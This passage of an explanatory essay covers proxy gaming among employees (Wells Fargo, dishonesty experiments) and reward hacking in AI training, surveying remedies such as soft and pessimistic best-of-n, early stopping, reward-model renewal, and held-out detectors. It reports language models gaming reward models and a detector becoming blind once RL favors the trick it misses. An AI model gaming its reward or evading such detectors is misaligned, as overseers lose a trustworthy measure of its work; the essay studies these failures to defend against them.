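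The data don't identify individual teachers, so some of the increase could have come from turnover. But in classes where cheating occurred, teachers were less likely to alter the answers of students whose scores didn't count toward the official results. Turnover can't explain why the same teacher would treat students in one class differently, which suggests that teachers adapted their behavior to the incentives.

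Cheating was also roughly 20% more likely when the share of a class's students counted in the official results was 10 percentage points higher. This share is the study's closest approximation to a graded measure of incentive strength, but classes with more excluded students may have differed in other ways.

### Who chooses a task that allows cheating

Most laboratory studies of dishonesty can't detect sorting, because the researchers decide who does which task. Abeler and colleagues excluded experiments that people could opt into after learning the rules. Houdek, Bahník and colleagues (2021), in *Selection effects on dishonest behavior*, gave people a choice of task in three experiments with 2,124 participants.

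In the first experiment, 622 Czech and Chinese participants predicted whether each of ten die rolls would be odd or even, and earned money for correct predictions. In one version, they entered each prediction before the roll, so they couldn't cheat. In the other, they made each prediction in their heads and said after the roll whether it was right. Everyone tried both versions. For the final round, some participants could choose a version or leave it to chance, while the researchers assigned the rest at random. Honest players would average five correct predictions.

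| How participants got their final version | Correct predictions reported in the earlier round that allowed cheating | Final round, if it allowed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the version that allowed cheating | 6.56 | 7.33 |
| Left it to chance and got that version | 5.81 | 5.88 |
| Had no choice and got that version | 5.89 | 6.07 |
| Chose the version that prevented cheating | 5.41 | – |

About 30% of the people who had a choice picked the version that allowed cheating. In the final round, this group reported 1.26 more correct predictions than people who had no choice. They had already reported 0.67 more in the earlier round, so about half of the gap existed before anyone chose. Some may have picked that version because they had been lucky with it, but luck doesn't explain why their reports then rose further.

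Letting participants choose also raised the overall average, from 5.53 to 5.89. About half of the participants could cheat whether or not they had a choice, so the increase came from which people could cheat, and from the choosers cheating more once they had chosen. The second and third experiments didn't find that people cheated more once they had chosen.

The third experiment gave weaker evidence of sorting. About 1,000 people recruited online tried to predict two coin tosses, with a single trial per round. An estimated 34% of those who later chose the version that allowed cheating had been dishonest in the earlier round, compared with 17% of those who avoided it. In the final round, an estimated 43% of the people who chose that version were dishonest, compared with 32% of the people assigned to it. A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

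### Why an entry fee can leave the worst cheaters

The second experiment tested whether a fee would discourage people from choosing the version that allowed cheating. The 501 participants predicted twelve rolls per round, so honest players would average six correct predictions. They chose a version twice, once with no fee and once with a fee of 25 Czech crowns (about $1.10) for the version that allowed cheating.

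The fee reduced the share who chose that version from 49% to 38% in one round and from 67% to 39% in the next. But it mostly kept out people who cheated only a little. Those who entered only when it was free reported an average of about 7 to 8 correct predictions. The 144 people who entered both times reported an average of 10.05 without the fee and 10.48 with it. Their extra earnings almost covered the fee. Houdek and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to recover the money or felt that paying entitled them to cheat.

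The fee therefore affected the average through both sorting and changes in behavior. Sorting had the larger effect, because the two groups differed by two to three predictions, while the same people increased their reports by only 0.43.

An entry fee can raise the average amount of over-reporting per entrant while lowering the total. Suppose 100 people always enter and another 100 enter only when entry is free, roughly the proportions in the experiment. Using the averages above, and 7.4 for the second group, the 200 entrants without a fee over-report by a total of about 545 predictions, and the 100 entrants with a fee by about 448. The total falls by 18%, while the average per entrant rises from 2.7 to 4.5. This leaves out about 47 people who, oddly, entered only when there was a fee. An employer who makes a job less attractive to stop gaming could likewise end up with fewer staff but more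 gaming per person.

Using information to discourage people from choosing the version that allowed cheating also backfired. Of the participants told that only 30% of people in an earlier experiment had chosen that version, 67% chose it, compared with 57% of those told that only 25% had chosen the honest version.

### The same choice in a real job

Several of the same researchers then looked for sorting among people who thought they were doing ordinary work. In *Self-Selection and Dishonest Behavior*, Vranka, Hudík and colleagues studied 284 people whom an IT firm had hired for an online task. The firm let 186 of them choose between automatic time recording and reporting their own hours, and the rest had to self-report. The firm's software timed everyone, so the researchers could see who exaggerated.

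Only 55 of the 186 people chose to report their own hours, and they didn't overstate them more than people who had no choice. Across both groups, the median overstatement was five minutes. People who scored low on a personality measure of honesty and humility were no more likely to choose to report their own hours, although low scorers had been more likely to choose the version that allowed cheating in two of the three laboratory experiments.

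This is evidence against strong sorting in that job, but it can't rule out a modest effect, because the confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 25 minutes on either side of the estimate. Many of the errors were probably honest, since 22% of workers understated their hours by more than ten minutes. The workers may also have chosen whichever method seemed more convenient without thinking about cheating, whereas people in the laboratory had played both versions first, which made the opportunity hard to miss.

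### What random assignment can hide

Houdek (2017), in *A Perspective on Research on Dishonesty*, argues that studies that randomly assign people to situations can correctly measure the effect of an incentive and still mislead employers. He borrows an example from Lazear and two other economists, in which a random sample includes many people who are afraid of heights, but few people with that fear build skyscrapers. Similarly, an experiment may show little cheating when nobody checks the results. But if a job advertisement said workers would be paid whatever they claimed and nobody would check, the applicants might behave very differently.

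Sorting can change how people's gaming responds to stronger incentives, as well as how much they game overall. In work reviewed by Kaushik and colleagues, Hilbig and Thielmann identified some people who cheat more as rewards rise and others who cheat less. If a larger reward raised the gaming rate from 20% to 60% in the first group and lowered it from 60% to 20% in the second, the overall rate would rise in a population drawn mostly from the first group and fall in one drawn mostly from the second.

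| Workforce | Gaming at a small reward | Gaming at a large reward |
|---|---|---|
| Half from each group | 40% | 40% |
| 80% from the first group | 28% | 52% |

An experiment with equal numbers from each group would find that the reward has no effect on gaming, but a firm that had mostly attracted the first group would see gaming almost double. The flat curves in laboratory studies may therefore be accurate for their participants but fail to predict gaming in a workplace that people choose to join.

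On the other hand, Houdek also notes that taking a job known for dishonesty can damage a person's reputation, which may discourage some people from choosing it even if they are willing to cheat.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

A scandal at the American bank Wells Fargo shows both routes operating in a large organization. To meet sales targets, employees opened accounts that customers didn't want and, in some cases, hadn't authorized. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents an investigation by the board's independent directors, based on 100 interviews and a search of more than 35 million documents.

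Managers called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the bank's regions to meet them. Targets also rose from year to year. If a branch met one target by opening accounts that nobody needed, the next target started from that inflated total, and the branch had to open even more. Gaming therefore increased the pressure that had caused it, and the threshold model leaves out this feedback.

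One sign of gaming was a fall in the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a token amount of money, from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. The share then rose above 95% by 2016 as the bank raised its targets more slowly and paid more attention to misconduct. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, nearly tripling per employee. The last figure may partly reflect greater awareness, because the *Los Angeles Times* exposed the practices that quarter.

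Employees gamed the funding figures too. The bank used the share of accounts that were funded as a quality measure and could cut some managers' bonuses if that share was too low. Some employees moved customers' money between accounts, or briefly deposited their own, to make new accounts look funded. The true decline in quality may therefore have been steeper than the figures show.

The clearest evidence that employees changed their behavior comes from "Jump into January", a yearly campaign in which the bank raised daily sales targets for the month. From 2008 onward, customers funded a smaller share of accounts every January than in an average month. The bank couldn't have replaced much of its staff each January, so most of this dip must have come from existing employees behaving differently.

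Wells Fargo also had strong conditions for sorting. Between 2011 and 2015, annual staff turnover ranged from 30% to 41%. The bank often promoted people for high sales, and witnesses said that it sometimes dismissed or transferred people for missing targets, though the investigators couldn't establish how many. These practices favored people who sold a lot, whether honestly or not. Some managers also taught their staff improper methods and brought those methods to new branches, so a promotion could change how other people behaved as well as who was in charge.

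By September 2016, the bank had also dismissed about 5,300 people for gaming. Senior executives were reassured that this was only about 1% of staff each year, but the figure included only those who got caught. Ordinary turnover replaced at least 30 times as many people, so if the pressure drove away honest employees even slightly faster than others, that could have outweighed the effect of the dismissals. The investigators didn't measure whether it did, so it is unknown how much of the rise in gaming came from sorting.

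### Two explanations for the same curve

No study appears to have measured gaming at several strengths of incentive while separating sorting from conduct. Houdek and colleagues' second experiment separates them, but it varies the cost of entering, not the reward for cheating. They also describe a similar experiment by Brassiolo and others, in which more of the honest people stayed away and more of those willing to cheat joined when participants could embezzle real money instead of artificial tokens. That experiment compares only two conditions, so it can't show whether sorting levels off or keeps growing as the reward rises.

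Selection and adaptation can produce the same figures. Suppose a firm finds that 16% of its staff game at a reward of 2, and that 84% do so a few years after it raises the reward to 3. The staff may have started with a mean threshold of 3, which sorting then lowered to 2. Or thresholds may have had a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.5 all along, with no sorting.

| | With sorting | Without sorting |
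|---|---|---|
| Gaming at the original reward of 2 | 16% | 16% |
| Just after the reward rises to 3 | 50% | 84% |
| A few years later | 84% | 84% |
| Just after the reward returns to 2 | 50% | 16% |

A firm could tell selection from adaptation by measuring gaming soon after each change in incentives, or by following the same employees throughout. Wells Fargo's recovery can't show which was responsible, because it took several years, long enough for most of the branch staff to have been replaced.

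Researchers could learn the shape of each curve by repeating the Rwandan teachers' experiment with several sizes of bonus and a separate measure of gaming. In Lazear's investor example, a tiny bonus is enough to complete the sorting, while in the threshold model sorting can continue as rewards rise. We can't tell from existing data which better describes gaming, or whether the people a large bonus attracts also respond to it more strongly.

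## Limiting gaming under each route

Anyone who applies a proxy can limit gaming in four steps:

1. Work out which route is raising the proxy, using the practical test.
2. Choose a measure of pressure that suits the route, such as the number of candidates for best-of-n, training steps or KL divergence for RL, and the size of the bonus for a workforce.
3. Estimate the target at several levels of pressure, using a measure that plays no part in the choosing, the training or the pay.
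4. Stop at the last level where the target was still clearly rising.

For best-of-n, sensible values of n to check are 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and so on, because KL divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In RL the checks have to be close together. When the odds of gaming grew by a fixed factor each step, the gaming rate went from 10% to 90% in 44 steps, so a developer who checks every 100 steps could miss the whole rise.

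The last step needs more data than people tend to expect. If the target is a success rate near 50%, distinguishing a fall of two percentage points from chance takes about 4,800 independent judgments at each level. A developer with only a few hundred should stop when the curve flattens rather than wait for it to fall.

| Source of gaming | What an overshoot looks like | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
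| Best-of-n | The target falls as n rises, though the base policy hasn't changed | Lower n |
| RL | The proxy keeps rising while the target falls, and one habit spreads to most answers | Return to an earlier saved copy of the model |
| Conduct effect | Gaming jumps soon after the bonus rises | Cut the bonus |
| Sorting effect | Gaming creeps up for years after the bonus rises | Change who joins and stays, because cutting the bonus leaves the same staff in place |

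### Softer selection, and how to tune it

Soft best-of-n, the softer selection from the robot tests, gives each of n answers a weight of exp(t × score) and draws one at random according to these weights. A larger t favors high scores more strongly. With t = 5, three answers that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a 57%, 35% and 8% chance of being drawn.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the divergence between the result and the tilted policy is at most

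(e^(t/2) − e^(−t/2))² / (4n)

With t = 5 and n = 1,000, this is 0.037 nats. With t = 10, the same guarantee requires about 150,000 answers. But the tilted policy is the best trade-off between KL divergence and the *proxy*, so the guarantee doesn't cover the target, and a developer still has to choose t.

Khalaf and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called HedgeTune:

1. Score a sample of answers with both the proxy and a trusted measure of the target.
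2. Replace each proxy score with its percentile.
3. Find the setting at which slightly more pressure would leave the average target unchanged.

For soft best-of-n, the third step means that at the right t, percentile and target are uncorrelated among the answers the method returns. If they were still positively correlated, more pressure would help.

The same algorithm can tune n in ordinary best-of-n, or the average number of candidates in Best-of-Poisson, a variant that picks the number of candidates at random. If proxy scores are uniformly distributed, Best-of-Poisson comes within 0.007 nats of the tilted policy with only that average to tune.

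In the test where Khalaf and colleagues misranked the top 5% of answers, tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. They also trained proxies on labels from a larger reward model, deliberately corrupting a quarter of the labels for some of them. Tuned soft selection reached the peak in true reward and avoided the decline. When the proxy and target conflicted throughout, the best setting was no selection.

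HedgeTune needs trusted scores for the initial calibration, and it assumes that the curve has at most one turning point. The curve in the rare-bonus example, where one answer in 1,000 gets 20 undeserved points, has two. A search for a point where the slope is zero could return n = 3,000, the bottom of the dip. Plotting the whole curve first avoids this mistake.

### Pessimism about rarely sampled answers

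The pessimistic algorithm from Huang and colleagues limits how far selection can favor rare answers, on which the reward model is least reliable:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff at which the average of max(0, score − cutoff)/β over these answers is 1. This quantity is the answer's weight, and β sets the degree of caution.
3. Go through the answers one at a time, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

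Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.1. The cutoff is then 0.5 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the highest-scoring answer is three times as likely to be accepted as the next. Raising β to 0.4 lowers the cutoff to 0.1, so any of the four can be accepted.

These weights exactly maximize the proxy score minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which averages the *square* of each answer's relative change in probability from the base policy. Chi-squared divergence penalizes large increases in the probability of rare answers far more than KL divergence does. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a policy that made one-in-a-trillion answers appear once in 1,000 draws had a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 500,000.

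The guarantee assumes rewards on a fixed scale and a known average squared error, ε², for the reward model on the base policy's answers. It also depends on coverage, C, which is how many times more likely a good comparison policy is, on average, to produce its own answers than the base policy is to produce them. A policy that picks evenly from the best quarter of answers has C = 4. With the right β and enough samples, the algorithm falls short of the comparison policy by at most about √(C × ε²), and no algorithm can improve on this rate in general. With C = 4 and ε² = 0.0001, the shortfall is at most about 0.02, ignoring constant factors. In the worst case, best-of-n falls short by about the cube root of C × ε², or 0.07, even with the best possible n.

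More samples never push the pessimistic algorithm's performance below its guaranteed level, though performance that starts above that level can still fall toward it. In tests on grade-school math with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 lowered a small model's accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n did slightly better, raising accuracy by 13.1% compared with 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best β but did not search for the best n.

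### Why plain best-of-n can be enough

In their defense of best-of-n, Sriraman and Block measure success by win rate against the base policy, and the reward model's error by the share of pairs of ordinary answers it ranks wrongly. The loss from gaming is then at most about n times this error, up to a logarithmic factor, while the loss from having too few candidates shrinks as n grows. They prove that no method restricted to sampling and scoring can improve on the best balance between these losses by more than a logarithmic factor, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal among such methods.

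This differs from Huang and colleagues' result because win rate counts a very bad answer and a slightly bad one equally, as one loss each. Win rate is a reasonable target for a chatbot's style but a poor one for a system in which one terrible answer can do great harm.

To guard against an n that is too large, Sriraman and Block also offer a variant that draws N answers, keeps the top N/M by proxy score and returns one of those at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, it picks from the top 20. The pressure now depends on M, and a larger N only makes the cutoff more accurate. The bound on the loss from gaming is about M times the reward model's error and doesn't worsen as N grows.

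In the rare-bonus example, with M = 100, a tenth of the returned answers have the bonus, and the target gain approaches 2.43 as N grows, without the dip seen in ordinary best-of-n. But with M = 1,000, the top slice eventually consists almost entirely of answers with the bonus, and the gain falls from 1.37 at N = 1,000 toward zero. This is consistent with the theorem, because its bound is already too loose at M = 1,000 to rule anything out. A developer therefore still has to tune M against an independent measure.

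The table compares the limits on a one-in-a-million exploit when each method draws 60,000 candidates and scores lie between 0 and 1.

| Method | Most that an answer's probability can grow | Limit on the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain best-of-n | 60,000 times | 5.8% |
| Soft, t = 5 | 148 times | 0.015% |
| Top slice, M = 100 | 100 times | 0.01% |
| Pessimistic, β = 0.1 | About 11 times | 0.001% |

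The same limits apply to rare good answers, which is the price of this protection.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

All of these methods treat two answers alike if they are equally rare and have equal scores. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, try to identify the individual answers on which the reward model is unreliable. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base policy. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the proxy score and choose the answer with the highest result.

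They trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and tested it on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. Each cell shows peak accuracy, then accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
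| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best, so using the reward model made the results worse there. Formatting may explain part of the penalty's benefit. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th, but that answer had also ignored the required format.

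The method treats unfamiliar answers as unreliable, so it also penalizes unusually good solutions. Yu and colleagues' proof that it beats best-of-n covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards.

### Stopping training early

In RL, the simplest remedy is to save copies of the model throughout training and use the one with the best independent score. The best of many noisy scores is probably too high, so the chosen copy needs a second evaluation on fresh prompts.

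In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that in RL on coding tasks without a penalty, the gaming rate reached 49.8% under the system prompt that matched training. A strong KL penalty suppressed gaming, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's, so the penalty had also blocked most of the useful learning.

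A more targeted penalty worked better. It discouraged answers that the initial model, in its default persona, would rarely give, and was computed on text the current model produced. Gaming fell to almost zero under all four system prompts tested, while the model kept most of its accuracy gain.

### Renewing the proxy in rounds

Early stopping can't raise the peak of the curve, but a better proxy can. In practice, developers often collect new human judgments on the current model's answers, train a new reward model on them and continue. Gao and colleagues use their RL formula to predict the benefit. If one round covers a distance d, the gold reward is

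d × (a − b × ln d)

Splitting the same distance into k rounds gives each round a distance of d/k, and a gain of

(d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)) = (d/k) × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

Adding up the k rounds gives

d × (a − b × ln d) + b × d × ln k

Renewal therefore adds b × d × ln k to the gold reward. In the earlier example, with a = 0.522 and b = 0.2, one round peaks at d = 5 with a gold reward of 1. Four rounds add 0.2 × 5 × ln 4, or about 1.39, for a total of 2.39. At d = 13.6, where a single round has lost its entire gain, four rounds would still give 3.77.

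This prediction assumes that the constants a and b stay the same in every round, so each new reward model has to be as useful on the current policy as the original was on the base policy. It also assumes that distances add up, so that two rounds of d = 2 take the model to d = 4, or 16 nats in total. Under the formula, the benefit grows without limit as k increases, which can't be right, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down once rounds become too short. They also point out that renewal doesn't reduce the losses captured by a, such as those from ordinary noise.

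Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested retraining the proxy reward model over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard for a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions, trained a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. Gaming tended to shrink from round to round and gold reward rose, but for most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds. Some gaming remained after the fourth round under every design they tested.

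Training each proxy on the data from all rounds so far gave the best results. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable, but policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from gaming they had already learned.

This supports renewal but doesn't cleanly test the formula. Each round used a full training run instead of a quarter of a fixed distance, and policies that restarted didn't accumulate distance. Combining the data also gave the fourth proxy four times as much data as the first, so some of the improvement may come from having more data rather than fresher data.

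### Adding penalties while training runs

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) update the proxy without retraining the reward model. Every five steps, a separate language model reads 32 recent answers and looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to favor. It can add one penalty to a list each time. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each match subtracts 0.5 from the reward. A penalty leaves the list once no answer triggers it.

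They tested this on clinical counseling and creative writing, using outside benchmarks that were not used in the reward. The table shows benchmark scores at the best checkpoint and at the end of training.

| Task | Reward model alone, peak → end | With penalties, peak → end |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical counseling | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Creative writing | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

For counseling, early stopping would have avoided a loss of 0.32 points, and the penalties raised the peak score by another 0.23. Without penalties, about 60% of counseling replies eventually started with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". With penalties, scores still fell after the peak, but by much less.

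Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. Training against the new version still led to gaming, and adding penalties still helped.

The method can only react to habits that are already fairly common, so it could easily miss a rare but dangerous exploit. Each sample contains 16 prompts with two answers each, and the method requires evidence from at least two of those prompts. If a habit appears independently in 1% of answers, a sample meets this requirement about 4% of the time, compared with 84% for a habit that appears in 10%.

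### Keeping some measures out of training

Baldo and colleagues could see the decline only because they kept the benchmarks out of the reward. Adding a benchmark to the reward might have improved training, but its score would then have been another proxy. The same trade-off applies to misalignment tests in MacDermott's calculation.

A developer with several measures can train on some and reserve the others as checks. The reserved measures should fail in different ways from those used in training. Two reward models trained on the same preferences may both favor long answers, so one is a poor check on the other.

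Reserved measures also become less reliable, as reused test sets do, if the developer keeps changing the training recipe in response to their scores. It helps to keep another set of prompts that nobody looks at until the end.

Training can affect parts of a model's output that the reward leaves out. Baldo and colleagues found that repeated patterns spread to the models' private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore not a fully independent check.

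### A filter that works for selection and fails in training

Suppose one answer in 10,000 games the proxy, and a developer builds a detector that catches 99% of these answers. The detector misses one trick, which appears once in a million answers.

With best-of-100, discarding the answers the detector catches works well. The limit on gaming falls from 1% to 0.01%, a hundredfold improvement.

Now suppose the developer gives detected answers no reward during RL, and the odds of undetected gaming grow by the fixed factor from earlier, e^0.1 per step. Without the detector, gaming would reach 50% after about 92 steps. With it, the trick it misses reaches 50% after about 138 steps, a delay of 46 steps. By then the detector flags almost no gaming, because nearly all of the remaining gaming is the kind it misses.

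The developer could make the detector useful again by keeping a second detector, with different blind spots, out of the reward and stopping optimization when that second detector starts to find more gaming.

### Matching remedies to people

The four gaming rates from the sales example show how much each kind of remedy could achieve at best.

| Remedy | Gaming rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| Screening and retention rules that restore the old staff mix | 0.18 |
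| Bonus design and audits that restore the old conduct | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.10 |

Perfect screening would leave half of the increase in place, because even the original staff game more under the bonus.

To keep sorting from favoring people who game, the firm needs a screening test that applicants can't easily prepare for, such as a check with customers from their previous job. It should also base promotions on sales that customers still want a year later, because promoting on raw sales rewards gaming, and track whether honest employees are leaving faster than others. Making the job less attractive to everyone is riskier, because it may mostly deter mild cheaters, as the entry fee did in Houdek and colleagues' experiment.

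To change employees' conduct, the firm can pay less per sale, avoid targets that rise automatically after a good year, or make gaming costly, as Safelite did by having installers repair their own bad work unpaid. Audits work only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a gamed sale earns an employee £50 and the firm checks one sale in ten. If the firm merely takes back the £50 when it finds gaming, the employee still earns £45 on average per gamed sale. To remove the incentive, the firm would have to charge an additional £450 penalty for each gamed sale it catches.

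An audit that affects pay is itself a proxy, and employees may learn to game it, as Wells Fargo employees did when they moved money to make new accounts look funded. To deal with this, the firm can draw two random samples of customers, using one to adjust bonuses and the other only to estimate how much gaming remains.

Some rules should limit gaming through both selection and adaptation. Suppose each salesperson makes 100 sales a year, and the firm pays a £50 bonus per sale only after confirming that the customer needed the product. If the staff carried on as before, pushy salespeople, who game half their sales, would earn £2,500 in bonuses, and careful ones, who game a tenth, would earn £4,500. Staff would no longer earn anything by gaming a sale, and the bonus would be worth £2,000 a year more to the careful applicants the firm wants to attract than to pushy ones.
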